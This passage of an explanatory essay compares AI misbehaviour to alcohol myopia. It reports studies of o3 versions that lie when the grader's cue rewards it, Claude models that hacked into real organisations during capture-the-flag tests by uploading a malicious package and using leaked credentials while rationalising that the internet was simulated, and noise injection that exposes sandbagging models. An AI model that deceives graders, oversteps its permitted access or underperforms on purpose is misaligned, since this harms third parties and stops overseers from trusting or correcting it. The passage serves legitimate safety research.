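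In the table of predictions, behaviour that reversed when the cue reversed counted in favour of the cue-driven account. Here the reversal is evidence of a lasting tendency. Like the shop assistant who watches the camera, the later version of o3 did opposite things in different conditions, and one tendency explains both. Training had determined which cue the model would follow, and that cue determined whether it lied.

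This is closer to a hidden motive than anything in the shutdown tests. An observer who saw the model keep its promises while the grader rewarded honesty would have had no reason to suspect it. But the tendency grew during training, so we need not suppose it was there from the start. Højmark and colleagues also measured it in the model gpt-oss-120b. Training that model to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

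The results are limited because the versions of o3 had no safety training, so they differ from the model that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. Reward-seeking is still a disposition, but Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation, since a model might think about graders when coding and hardly at all in casual conversation.

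### Break-ins on the real internet

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system, so the model did have access.

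In its first report, in July, Anthropic described three such incidents among 141,006 test runs. It considered them closer to operational mistakes than to misconduct, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thought it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. People make the same mistake when they accept a drunk man's own account of why he threw a punch.

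In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model treated nearly everything it found as part of an elaborate simulation. To test whether it could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence, without the rest of the record, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1 per cent of the time.

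Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with one detail changed.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added technical signs that the internet was real | The model mentioned this possibility more often, but acted much as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a blunt statement that the computer was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though it looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
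| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder to stay within the exercise, just before the next step | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three steps earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was a long-established business | It went on accessing the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target's system forbidding access | It went on in 23%, mostly just reading |
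| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm note from the operator forbidding access | It never went on |

The two models apparently responded to different cues. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, so more proof that the company was real made no difference. Mythos 5 had reasoned that nothing was real, and only an unmistakable statement to the contrary changed what it did.

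### Narrowed attention, or a drive to finish?

Some of this looks like alcohol myopia. A plain, recent reminder stopped Mythos 5, much as a bouncer at the door might stop a drunk man, but a reminder only a few steps old had lost over half its effect. The model could recognise each piece of evidence on its own but neglected it in the middle of a task. An inhibiting cue apparently had to be very salient to compete with the exercise.

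The main objection is that Mythos 5 often did notice. When it was about to commit to the upload, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Unlike a myopic drinker, it noted the warning and found a reason to carry on. Sober people do this too. After six hours on a mountain, a climber may see dark clouds clearly and decide that they are moving away.

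Other results also suggest that the model was rationalising. Soon after it settled on the plan, Mythos 5 wrote in up to 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. Within about 200 further actions, the share fell to about 15 per cent, even though the evidence had not weakened. It also mentioned possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubts, but those tools can produce false explanations.

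The models needed an excuse in the first place because they had a drive to finish tasks. Anthropic's internal research model, which was involved in another incident, lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically. In replays with unmistakable evidence that its new targets were real, it never attacked them, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. When Anthropic instead told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but a software fault prevented it. So the drive was not overwhelming in either model, and they kept going when the task was still open and they had no way to stop.

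Some evidence suggests that training produced this drive. During the development of Mythos 5, Anthropic removed some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of such exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. However, milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, and Anthropic found no single cause. A learned drive to finish is therefore the more likely explanation, but how it arose is uncertain.

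The two explanations can also work together. If the drive prompted the behavior, the long record of the model's own earlier steps may have acted as a cue that made the next step seem normal. That would explain why a reminder lost its effect so quickly. Similarly, a drinker who has already shouted at his friend once may find the second insult easier.

Newer models do the same thing less often. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records for a separate inquiry.

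### Adding noise to a model's weights

None of these experiments impaired a model, so none is a close parallel to drinking. Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026), in *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, found that language models made to write like drunk people became less safe and less discreet, but the researchers treat drunk language as a proxy and do not claim to model intoxication. An experiment that damaged the model's workings and left the prompt unchanged would be a closer parallel.

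In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice and colleagues impaired models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They told some models to underperform and trained others to do well only when the prompt contained a password. They then added small random changes, or noise, to the models' weights. The sandbagging models' scores went up, although one would normally expect random damage to make a model worse.

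The likely reason is that a sandbagging model has to suppress answers it is able to give, and noise can disrupt the suppression before it destroys the ability. When the password was present and the trained models had nothing to suppress, noise never improved their scores.

Adding noise to the sandbagging models is the clearest case in which impairing a system reveals something hidden. It resembles simple disinhibition more than alcohol myopia, because the noise weakened a restraint without making any cue more noticeable. But it revealed an ability rather than a motive. Suppose a man at a party pretends that he can't speak French, then corrects someone's French grammar after four glasses of wine. The other guests learn that he knows French, but not whether he was hiding it out of modesty, as a joke or to eavesdrop. The researchers already knew why the models underperformed, because they had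 told or trained them to do so.

The method also works better on some models than on others. In 61 per cent of trials with one model and all trials with another, a single dose of noise raised a sandbagging model's score by more than the largest rise it caused in an ordinary model's score. The researchers found no single amount of noise that suited every model and test. A model whose score doesn't rise may have no hidden ability, or the noise may have been too weak to disrupt the sandbagging or so strong that it also damaged the ability.

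Researchers could test for something like alcohol myopia by adding the same noise to a model's weights in two versions of one situation, one with a prominent temptation and the other with a prominent warning. The effect would resemble alcohol myopia only if the model became more reckless than an undamaged copy in the first version and more cautious in the second. There is no strong reason to expect this, because random noise would not specifically weaken the influence of the less noticeable cue.
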